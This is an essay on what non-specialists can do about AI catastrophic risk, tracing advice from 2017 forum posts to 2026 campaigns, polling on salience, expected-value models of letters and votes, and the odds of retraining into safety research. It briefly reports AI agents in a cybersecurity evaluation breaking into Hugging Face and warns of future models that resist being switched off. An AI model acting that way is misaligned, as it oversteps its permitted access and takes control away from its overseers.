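# What non-specialists can do about AI risk, and whether advice such as learning to code helps

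## Who the advice is for and how it has changed since 2017

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several companies that build the most powerful AI systems, warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning that it kills very many people or takes control away from humanity for good, with human extinction as the worst case. They worry because companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, and nobody has a dependable way to make such a system pursue the goals its builders intended. Companies are also handing more of the work of AI development to AI models, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, and progress could then move faster than humans can check it. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, describes the point of no return as the moment when companies have models that are smarter than people in every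 way, do not do what people want, and cannot be controlled or switched off. Rodriguez thinks this could happen within 12 to 18 months, but allows that there may be more time.

Very few people can affect AI risk directly. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The case for asking everyone else to act rests on the claims that governments could restrain those experts and that voters can influence governments. The advice is therefore for non-specialists, people who neither research AI nor work on AI policy and who have limited spare time. It has changed a great deal since 2017.

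### The 2017 list

In early 2017 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum posted draft advice on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. It was written for the average member of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The intended readers already thought AI was probably the most important problem in the world, but they doubted they had the talent to help. Many people in the field held that alignment needed careful, independent thinkers and that merely having the correct opinion was of little use, which left these readers with no obvious next step.

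For people with little or no technical background, the author suggested four things:

- Give 1%, or more if it does not rule out worthwhile career risks, to research and training organisations. First among them was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the author considered the readiest to turn money into safety research.
- Volunteer for routine work such as helping to run conferences and workshops. For AI in particular this meant living in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston, Oxford, Cambridge or London.
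- Take on projects that build deep skills, above all the habit of noticing what needs doing and then doing it, preferably in groups.
- Follow a reading list and practise thinking critically about it. The author admitted that this had no obvious second step.

People with a technical bent or a willingness to learn a lot were also advised to study the alignment syllabuses that MIRI and 80,000 Hours had put together. Talented programmers could learn deep learning, keep up with the research and try to get into a leading AI company, where they might influence its direction.

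Nearly every item on this list was a way to become an insider or fund one. The author assumed that all effort would eventually have to produce insights about alignment, influence over how researchers build AI, or the ability to slow AI research down. They thought mainstream politics was harder than coordinating companies and, "to a first approximation", useless for these purposes.

Commenters on the post were even warier about the public. When one reader proposed correcting misconceptions in online debates, another replied that this could easily do net harm, because AI safety already had a reputation as a cause for outsiders who knew little about AI. The author shared the concern and wanted people to learn how to persuade the right audience before arguing online. This was reasonable when few voters had any view on the subject. But it left an awkward problem, which the author acknowledged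 in the post. If everyone without special expertise goes into "community building", they end up recruiting people to recruit more people.

### From forum posts to public campaigns

*How can average people contribute to AI safety?*, a later post on the same forum and on the discussion site LessWrong, was written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. It divides people into those with great leverage over AI, those who worry about it but have no special influence, and the general population, which has little awareness or influence. The advice is for the middle group, specifically the typical LessWrong reader. It recommends becoming informed, talking to friends and family, reading and commenting on the specialist forums, running existing safety tests on AI models or writing literature reviews, donating (the suggested start is $100), attending a protest, and not doing harm.

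Protest is new here, as is the idea that public opinion is an asset. The author cites a poll in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Much of the list is still advice to join an expert conversation, and some of the experts were unenthusiastic. One LessWrong reader objected that the site did not need a stream of comments from new users.

MIRI itself changed more sharply. In 2017 it was the forum author's first choice for anyone who wanted to fund technical research. On its *Take Action* page, which includes a hiring notice from October 2024, MIRI's "primary call to action" for many readers is to start conversations about the risk of extinction. MIRI now wants an international "off-switch", meaning the agreements and physical infrastructure that governments would need to shut down hazardous AI projects. It still supports some alignment research but thinks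 the odds of success with superintelligence are very low. It also rejects the 2017 view of who is fit to speak, because it believes nobody needs years of technical experience to understand why rushing to build vastly smarter machines is a bad idea. But it asks people to be candid, to favour a broad coalition over a small passionate one, and to keep the issue from becoming a partisan fight. The page still covers donations and careers, lower down.

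Campaign groups go further in the same direction and ask for much less effort at a time. PauseAI wants a pause in training more powerful general AI systems, usually through a treaty. Its *Take action* page lists emailing politicians, protesting, lobbying, talking to acquaintances, handing out flyers and donating. ControlAI seeks a ban on superintelligence, and its *How You Can Help* page offers tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes and a weekly task that takes five minutes.

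By autumn 2026 similar requests were coming from outside the AI safety world. 5 Calls, a general American activism site, lists *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* among 52 issues that include food assistance and public lands. *Open Thread 451*, posted in September on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, lists options for readers who are not company founders, mathematicians or AI company staff. They can write to a representative, get involved with PauseAI, pledge to join a march on Washington that MIRI will hold if 100,000 people sign up, or donate. The blogger points out that wealthy funders already cover most of the obvious causes, but that some partisan groups and candidates cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. The blogger calls the list boilerplate and admits to still looking for a good answer.

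Wiblin's list of 25 November 2026 names seven projects for people who cannot switch to the issue full time, and recommends picking one and starting that week. It opens with these:

1. Tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about your concerns. Wiblin thinks people judge which views are sensible by listening to people they trust, and suggests sending material to acquaintances who are starting to worry.
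2. Say what you think on social media, repeatedly. Wiblin reports that somebody is funding bot farms to create the impression that most people want to race ahead, and argues that journalists and policymakers who scan these sites will be misled unless real people post too.
3. Contact elected representatives by letter, by phone and in person.

### Why the advice moved towards public pressure

The old and new lists call for different kinds of effort. Insider work, such as researching alignment, drafting policy or arguing inside a company, depends on scarce skills or access. One exceptional person can matter a great deal, and a weak contributor may need more supervision than their help is worth. Public pressure means many people trying to make politicians or companies face consequences for ignoring an issue. It takes little skill, and almost no single participant matters much. If it works, it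 does so because officials can see how many people take part. Wiblin argues that insiders cannot supply this pressure, because there are too few of them and officials need to learn what ordinary people think.

The argument for pressure also depends on how AI gets built. Superintelligence research needs specialised machines worth tens of billions of dollars, made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. Wiblin concludes that the US government could easily stop a race if this were its top priority. The standard objection is China, and Wiblin answers that a treaty would be in both countries' interest if both saw the danger, and that otherwise the United States could try technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. This answer is far more speculative than the point about factories, since public concern in one country doesn't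 determine what another government will do.

MIRI and PauseAI were already making the case for pressure by 2024, but the events of 2026 made the shift much more urgent. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", meaning slow the most advanced development. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The companies doubted they could slow down on their own, and the decision lay with politicians. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

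The titles in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) follow these events closely. A post on 27 October explained why Silicon Valley could not slow AI on its own. Another on 13 November set out a plan for the new Congress, and Wiblin's list for the public came out on 25 November.

Retraining can take years, and a plan that needs five years to produce results is of little use to someone who expects a point of no return within 18 months. Even so, 80,000 Hours has kept its career advice while adding calls for public pressure. Five days after Wiblin's list appeared, Rodriguez urged listeners who could change jobs to do so for 2027, and said that earlier answers to the same question had been closer to "maybe". 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recommends advocacy, including mobilising grassroots movements, as a career in itself.

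### Concern and salience in the 2026 polls

Wiblin thinks that most people already agree with those who worry about AI risk, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". Pollsters distinguish concern, which is what people think about an issue, from salience, which is how important the issue is to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take.

In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", against about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults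 on 24–27 September, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Wiblin writes that large majorities in Europe and Australia feel the same way, though the Associated Press story linked for the claim appears to be about the American poll.

How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues, while the economy came first with 84%. Pew ran the survey from 28 September to 4 October and reached 3,917 registered voters, a number given in its *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026). The partisan gap was clear here as well,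 with 54% of people backing Democratic candidates calling AI very important, against 34% of those backing Republicans. In AP-NORC's survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, a smaller share, 35%, named AI among the most important issues for their vote, and 85% named the economy, EconoTimes reported.

Questions like these make minor issues look more important than they are, because a respondent can call ten things very important. Gallup (2026) instead asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. AI does not have its own row in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. Even the high cost of living drew only 13% of answers in September 2026, so an issue has to worry people a great deal to show up at all. The word "today" also biases answers toward present troubles, while the worst fears about AI concern the future.

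AI ranks higher among people's concerns when they are asked about a longer period. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, according to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*. AI ranked above immigration and energy security.

Wiblin's plan requires AI to be the country's first, second or perhaps third priority, and it is far from that on any of the American measures. Protest turnout also suggests this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance at a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

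Some of the existing public concern about AI is about jobs and data centres rather than catastrophe. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like them for it. A politician who sees this may reasonably conclude that voters want action on jobs and local building projects, and so do nothing about superintelligence.

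### Who has told the public to learn to code

Hardly anyone seems to advise non-specialists to learn to code. The 2017 author directed talented programmers towards deep learning, but those people could already program, and the technical syllabus was for readers prepared to learn a great deal. *How can average people contribute to AI safety?* comes closest. It says that learning machine learning "also seems useful" and proposes running safety tests on existing models, though it adds that such work does not necessarily require advanced technical skills. It is also written for LessWrong regulars.

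MIRI lists computer security and alignment research among the careers it considers promising. Campaigners ask the general public to send emails, make phone calls, talk to people, attend events and give money. Advice to learn programming is for students and people changing careers, as a route into the field.

In a 2024 version of *Take action*, PauseAI advised people new to alignment research to consider switching to advocacy unless they were extremely skilled or had a significant new insight, arguing that without a pause there would not be enough time.

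## How to judge advice meant for many people

PauseAI's 2024 suggestion that most newcomers to alignment research should consider advocacy rests on a comparison between two uses of the same hours. Anyone who recommends a coding course, a donation or a march makes a comparison like this, usually without showing it. A rough estimate lets readers check the advice for themselves:

*Value of acting = chance of doing it well enough to count × chance that this changes an outcome × size of the change − harm done − value of what you gave up*

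Most people can write an email to a legislator about an AI bill that is good enough to count. The chance that it changes the legislator's position is tiny. If it does, the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether that position decides the bill's fate and how much the bill would reduce the risk. The email takes about ten minutes and does almost no harm unless it is abusive or wrong. By contrast, retraining as a safety researcher takes thousands of hours, and many people who try will not get a research job.

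People most often misjudge the chance that their action changes an outcome. The relevant quantity is the marginal effect, the difference one more person makes given what others would have done anyway. If 300 people already fill a 300-seat hearing room, one more arrival doesn't increase attendance, however much the hearing achieves.

### Posts, donations and replaceability

An adviser talking to one person can treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, but advice that reaches thousands of people changes what they do, and so changes how much each can achieve. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) likens this to moving from a single-player game to a multiplayer one. Judging an action by comparing the world with it to the world without it worked well in the early days of effective altruism, but became less reliable once thousands of members were responding to one another.

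Applying for a job becomes less worthwhile as more people apply. If ten safety posts attract 200 equally promising applicants, each has a 5% chance. If a popular article raises the number to 1,000, the chance falls to 1%. Five times as many people spend their evenings preparing, and the organisations still hire ten. They can choose from a larger pool, but each extra applicant adds less to that benefit.

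Effective altruists have already made this mistake. According to *The career and the community* (2019), they first told people that their movement was short of money, and then that it was short of talent. The second message misled many capable people, especially recent graduates without work experience, who became disillusioned when they could not find jobs in the movement. 80,000 Hours had to publish a correction.

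80,000 Hours had also oversimplified an earlier idea, replaceability. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job and performed many of the same operations. 80,000 Hours sometimes told people that the direct impact of taking a job was therefore close to zero. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), fearing that it had put people off valuable jobs, including its own. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or the next-best candidate may be much worse. A good runner-up can do something useful elsewhere. The true effect of taking a job is smaller than it looks, but how much smaller depends on the job. You can ask the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

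Donations raise the same problem. Todd (2018), in *Doing good together*, imagines a research institute that is $100,000 short. If one donor holds back, others will probably fill the gap over time, so that donor's gift would do less good than the institute does on average. The gift would still do some good, because it frees the other donors to fund something else and saves the institute time.

### When an action matters only past a threshold

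Public pressure works differently, because a legislator may ignore a handful of letters and respond to a thousand. Suppose that an office will back an AI bill once it receives a certain number of letters, and that, as far as outsiders know, this threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 2,000. If 700 people write, including you, your letter makes the difference only when the threshold is exactly 700. If it is lower, the other 699 letters would have been enough, and if it is higher, the office does nothing even with yours. So your letter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the office's decision.

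Together the 700 writers have a 35% chance of moving the office, or 1 in 2,000 each. Each writer's chance would be the same with 50 letters or 1,900. So a letter, unlike a job application, keeps its value as more people write, until the total passes 2,000 and further letters add nothing.

Philosophers have used this reasoning to argue that an individual should stop buying factory-farmed chicken. Alastair Norcross supposes that the industry cuts production once for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. If each of them ate 25 chickens a year, a person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the breeding of 250,000 birds a year, or 25 on average.

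The weak point is the assumption that every tipping point is equally likely. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. If each purchase had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts, it would cause one more shirt on average. But given Richard's sales record, sales will almost certainly not land on the tipping point, so buying a shirt has practically no effect on how many he prints. Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on how far away the tipping point is than on how many people are involved.

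The value of one more letter to an office depends on how many other people write. If the office ignores any campaign with 1,500 letters or fewer and a group can usually produce 100, one more letter is almost worthless. If the group can produce 1,600, and the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,501 to 2,000, each letter has a 1 in 500 chance of being the one that tips the decision. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues, in reply to Budolfson, that whatever makes one person's effort pointless will often make the whole group's effort pointless too, unless the group is big enough to exceed the number the office ignores. An organiser should therefore estimate roughly how many people are needed, and whether the campaign can find them, before asking anyone to write.

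### What the voting literature adds

Voting is the best-studied threshold case, since the law fixes the tipping point and officials count every vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* describes the "paradox of voting", which goes back to a 1957 book by Anthony Downs. It is surprising that anybody votes, because for nearly everyone the time and effort appear to outweigh the expected benefit. Jason Brennan, the Georgetown professor who wrote the entry, is a leading critic of the idea that people should vote to change the result. An earlier version put the expected benefit of a typical vote for a good candidate at "far less than a millionth of a penny". Brennan has since expanded the entry, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Updated Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Overview* (2025).

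In Brennan's best-known example, a candidate would bring the public $33 billion in benefits, 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5% chance of choosing that candidate. The expected value of one vote is about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, shows that this figure comes from an unrealistic model. Brennan's calculation treats every voter as an independent toss of the same slightly biased coin. With 122 million tosses, the trailing candidate has less than a 1 in 10²⁶⁰⁰ chance of winning or tying, even though the race is close. Real forecasts are much less certain.

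In Barnett's own argument, voting is worthwhile when ½ × B × d > c, where B is the benefit to everyone of electing the better candidate, d is the chance that your vote makes or breaks a tie, and c is the cost of voting. The half is there because a tie would already give the better candidate an even chance. Since the result affects every citizen, B can be written as b × N, where N is the number of citizens and b is the average benefit per person. If d is at least 1/N, N cancels out, and voting is worthwhile whenever b is more than twice c.

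To show that d is often this large, Barnett imagines an election with a million other voters and an underdog with at least a 10% chance of winning. He assumes that favourites who lose come within ten points at least half the time. The favourite then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote totals, and an exact tie is at least as likely as any other total in it. So the chance of a tie is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. The assumption about narrow upsets looks safe, since favourites lost 12 US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 and came within ten points in 11 of them. For Brennan's example, Barnett calculates that a vote is worth at least $134.92.

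The philosopher Toby Ord independently reached a similar result in *Casting the decisive vote*, using weaker assumptions. If n people vote and the underdog's chance of winning is p, the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least 2p/n. That is at least one in 5n if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and one in 50n if the underdog has a 1% chance. Ord points out that Brennan's model practically rules out events that have already happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote in one district.

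Estimates for the 2008 US presidential election support the same conclusion. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state forecasts made a week before the election. It estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance. The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* uses the example of a better president being worth $100 to each of 300 million people. A vote would then be worth about $500 to the country on average, and about $3,000 in those four states. In *Casting the decisive vote*, Ord cautions that if California ever came down to one vote, the rest of the country would probably have swung so far to the Republicans that California's result would not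 change who won.

Barnett uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer people who feel that a 1 in 100 million chance will never happen and that a sensible person would ignore it. If there were many reactors with many parts, engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million fault would soon cause a disaster.

Only some of this reasoning about elections carries over to AI campaigns. Nobody publishes forecasts of how many letters will sway an office, and there may be no such number. An election also decides who holds power, while a legislator who changes position supplies only one vote among hundreds. For elections with two levels, Ord multiplies the chances, and the same method works here. If a letter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving an office, and that office has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether a law passes, the letter has a 1 in 2 million chance of changing the law. Letters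 to legislators whose position is already firm are worth much less, like votes in safe seats.

### When more people can mean more harm

Some actions do harm when people do them badly, and a wide appeal reaches careless people too. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a call to argue about AI risk in public. Of these, 950 do 1 point of good each. The other 50 make false or abusive claims that journalists repeat, and each does 30 points of harm. The total is −550 points, although 95% of the volunteers helped. The 2017 forum commenters who feared that amateur outreach would backfire made this kind of argument. Whether they were right depends on how common and how damaging bad outreach is, and organisers can reduce both with training or a script.

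A separate danger arises when any one person can act on behalf of everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several well-meaning people who each judge, with some honest error, whether a step would do good. A harmful step still happens if just one of them overrates it badly enough. If each person has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the step has a true value of −1 and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1, so one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and about 97% with 20. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin,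 to do it.

Sending a scripted email rarely creates this problem, because one email commits nobody else. Threatening a researcher in a movement's name does, because the public may blame everyone in the movement. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Talk to the others who could act, and compare reasons.
- Before going ahead, suppose that you are the most optimistic of them and that all the others have decided against it. In their simple model, someone in a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero.
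- Follow the majority's decision even if you still think it is wrong.

Lone dissenters have often been right, which is the obvious objection to deferring to a majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this point. They reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential. In an AI campaign, caution seems right before steps that are hard to undo, since asking other members first takes little effort. It is a much weaker reason to keep quiet about one's own views. Majority votes also work best when people make different mistakes, and supporters who all read the same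 few websites may make the same ones.

### Two uses of 100 spare hours

Suppose someone with 100 spare hours could either start retraining for a technical safety post or run a small letter-writing drive aimed at one legislator. The unit for comparing the two is a year of competent safety research that nobody else would have done. All inputs are illustrative.

Retraining takes 2,000 hours, so 100 hours count as one twentieth of it. Someone who completes the retraining has a 5% chance of getting a research post. They would stay for ten years, and 30% of their work would not have happened otherwise. The expected gain from 100 hours is therefore 1/20 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.0075 years of research.

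The letter drive produces 40 letters, 30 of them good enough to count. Each of those 30 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning the office's support for the bill, for a total of 1.5%. The ten careless letters each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning a friendly office against the bill, which lowers the total to 1.4%. The office has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes, and the law is worth 1,000 years of research, so the drive is worth 0.014 years of research. That is 0.0065 years more than the other option, which the person gives up by choosing the letter drive.

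| What changes | Retraining | Letter drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0075 | 0.014 |
| The chance of a post is 1% | 0.0015 | 0.014 |
| The chance of a post is 20% | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| The letters never get near the tipping point | 0.0075 | −0.001 |
| The law is worth 100 years of research | 0.0075 | 0.0014 |
| The law is worth 10,000 years of research | 0.0075 | 0.14 |

The answer depends most on the value of the law. The letter drive does more good if the law is worth more than about 540 years of research, and reasonable people could put that value a thousand times higher or lower. Training programmes can report their acceptance rates, and campaigners can count letters, but nobody can measure how many years of research a treaty is worth. The same question divides PauseAI from people who favour research. PauseAI thinks research cannot succeed in time without a pause, so it values a year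 of research very little and a treaty a great deal.

The retraining figure is also too optimistic for anyone who will never find the other 1,900 hours. At 100 hours a year the course would take 20 years, and someone who stops after the first 100 hours has learned some programming but is no closer to a post. Retraining is therefore another threshold case for people with little spare time.

### What the numbers leave out

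In some cases nobody can estimate the chance that one person's action will make a difference. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, writes mainly about driving and flying, but notes that signing a petition or joining a protest raises the same difficulty. It is hard to believe that a government's decision will depend on one signature. Even if there is a small chance that it will, it may be impossible to know how small, or to weigh it against the time and effort involved. A range of values, as in the table, reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, but a wide enough range will not show whether the action is worthwhile.

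An estimate for one action also leaves out what a person has already done. Nefsky compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to go hiking. If the two trips produce the same emissions and benefit the drivers equally, then by this calculation either both trips are acceptable or neither is, though most people would judge the two women differently. Likewise, an hour of campaigning has the same estimated value whether the person has already given 500 hours or none, so the estimate can't show how much anyone is obliged to do.

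A commenter on *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* pointed out that parties look at the margin of victory when they choose later candidates and policies, so every vote has a small effect even when no single vote is decisive. Similarly, an office that tallies its letters might give an issue a little more attention for each additional hundred. If so, the threshold calculation would be too pessimistic.

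Many people also act out of fairness or solidarity rather than because they expect to change the result. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, accept such motives but argue that their strength should depend on how much good the action is likely to do. They borrow an example from Nefsky in which two starving hikers are beside a vending machine that sells $4 granola bars and gives no change. Three passers-by have a $5 bill, a $10 bill and a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter buys nothing more, so the third person has little reason to put it in, even as a way of taking part. Nye and colleagues conclude that people should spend more time organising unions, lobbying and getting voters to the polls in close elections, and less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

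## From learning to code to doing safety work: the steps and the odds

Retraining is a poor use of 100 spare hours if it takes 2,000 hours in all and leads to a research post one time in 20. Both numbers were guesses. Training programmes now publish enough about their applicants and graduates to make better estimates, but there is almost no data on the early steps.

Anyone who advises a worried beginner to learn to code is relying on a series of steps. The beginner learns to program, learns machine learning (the methods for training AI systems on data), reproduces the results of published papers, gets into a training programme, gets a job in technical safety, and then produces work that makes a catastrophe less likely. Technical safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. The chance of completing the whole series is the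 product of the chances of passing each step.

### Where the advice comes from

Later career guides often send engineers to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), an essay by Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, then a young AI company focused on safety. Writing a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, Jones argued that people in AI safety could now run experiments, where previously they could only predict what might go wrong. Each experiment needed a lot of custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had learned to build it. Jones wrote that anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library should apply at once, because the main safety groups wanted to interview them.

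Jones's advice was for people who could already pass the test or could do so after a month or two of effort, not for beginners. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining. Jones had meant to write a companion post on how to reach that level, but found the subject much harder than expected. In the comments, one reader asked how an average engineer with more than five years' experience could become the kind Jones wanted. An experienced engineer who was raising a child did not apply because they could only work part-time and remotely. Others discussed a machine learning bootcamp, run by the safety organisation Redwood Research, that had received 500 applications for 30 places. This was in 2021, before AI systems could write much of the code themselves.

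Career guides describe a longer series of steps. In its review of technical safety research as a career, 80,000 Hours recommends learning the programming language Python, some calculus, linear algebra and statistics, then deep learning (the branch of machine learning behind today's AI), and usually some background in AI safety. It says applicants need a quantitative background and that the jobs can be very hard to get. A course handout based on Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* lists similar steps as default actions: taking a programming course, taking a machine learning course, replicating some papers, starting to write about alignment, and applying for internships, residencies and PhDs.

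### Learning to program and learning machine learning

80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in under a year, but warns that others may need several years. A complete beginner probably needs at least 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time study, just to program at a professional standard. That number is a guess, as is any figure for how many people give up on the way.

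There is better evidence on how long it takes to learn machine learning. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, asked the 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 course how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, or about 380 hours of full-time study. These people already programmed well, and 12 held or were working towards a doctorate, so a beginner would need longer. One participant thought they would have learned less than a tenth of it alone, and another valued the course more for "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" than for its speed.

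Money is a smaller obstacle than time. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours each. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to move into the field. Most people mainly give up their evenings, or their salary if they leave a job.

### Reproducing papers

To reproduce a paper, a learner writes the code for someone else's experiment and tries to get the published result. Because the result is known, the learner can tell whether the code works. Getting it to work usually takes a lot of debugging. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) calls this practice essential for research contributors, who carry out projects that other people propose. Research leads, who choose the projects, usually have a PhD, which takes four to six years, so the contributor's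 job is the realistic target for someone retraining.

Rogers-Smith quotes a rough test from the AI company DeepMind. If you can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and share the company's interests, it would probably want to interview you. Rogers-Smith suggests replicating a few foundational papers and publishing the code, which could easily take more than 500 hours in total.

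Strong software engineers may be able to skip much of this. Rogers-Smith advises them to consider applying immediately for jobs that need no machine learning, and quotes Anthropic's view that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." BlueDot Impact also tells engineers that they don't need to spend hundreds of hours studying machine learning first. Strong engineers can rewrite slow research code so that experiments take hours instead of days, or find out why a batch of safety tests keeps failing overnight. Researchers need this work, but someone who has just finished a Python course cannot do it.

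### Getting into a training programme

MATS runs a research fellowship of about 12 weeks in which some 120 fellows work with about 100 mentors. MATS pays each fellow $19,200 and provides free housing, food and $24,000 worth of computing. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. An automated first screen passed 1,991 of them, and a scoring stage cut the number to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants, received offers.

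Other programmes are about as selective. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer course and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers), an acceptance rate of 5% or 6%. Pivotal, another research fellowship, usually accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR, which is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend, is easier to enter. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that SPAR took about 300 people in one round, and yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, puts its acceptance rate at around 18%. For people who cannot leave a job, TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time technical course.

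Being able to program gives an applicant only a small advantage. When MATS scored applicants to its largest track, research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical score, or about a tenth of the total. MATS also cut the research score by up to 40% for people whose experience was far from the mentors' topics. In the four previous rounds, only about 2% of applicants had not been to college. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and eight of its 26 finishers were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they started.

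The programmes are also getting harder to enter. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three rounds earlier. Kidd, a co-director of MATS, once put the acceptance rate at about 15%.

A rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. Kidd says many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. MATS (2026) found that everything in an application together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who was admitted, but not how mentors rated them. Coding may still matter, because MATS could only rate the people it admitted, and most weak coders had already been rejected.

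Applicants can try again, and about 26% of those who applied for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Each attempt takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on questions from particular mentors. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, then reversed the decision after two mentors, surprised at the result, got in touch.

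### From a programme to a post

Most people who complete these programmes stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports 90% for AI safety or security. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, compiled profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay judged this quickly and by eye, with no formal definition of safety work. The sample also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field may be less likely to do.

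These figures don't show how many people would have found a job anyway. At the end of ARENA's summer course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those processes came about because of the course. ARENA considers these two its clearest effect on careers so far, though neither had yet led to a job.

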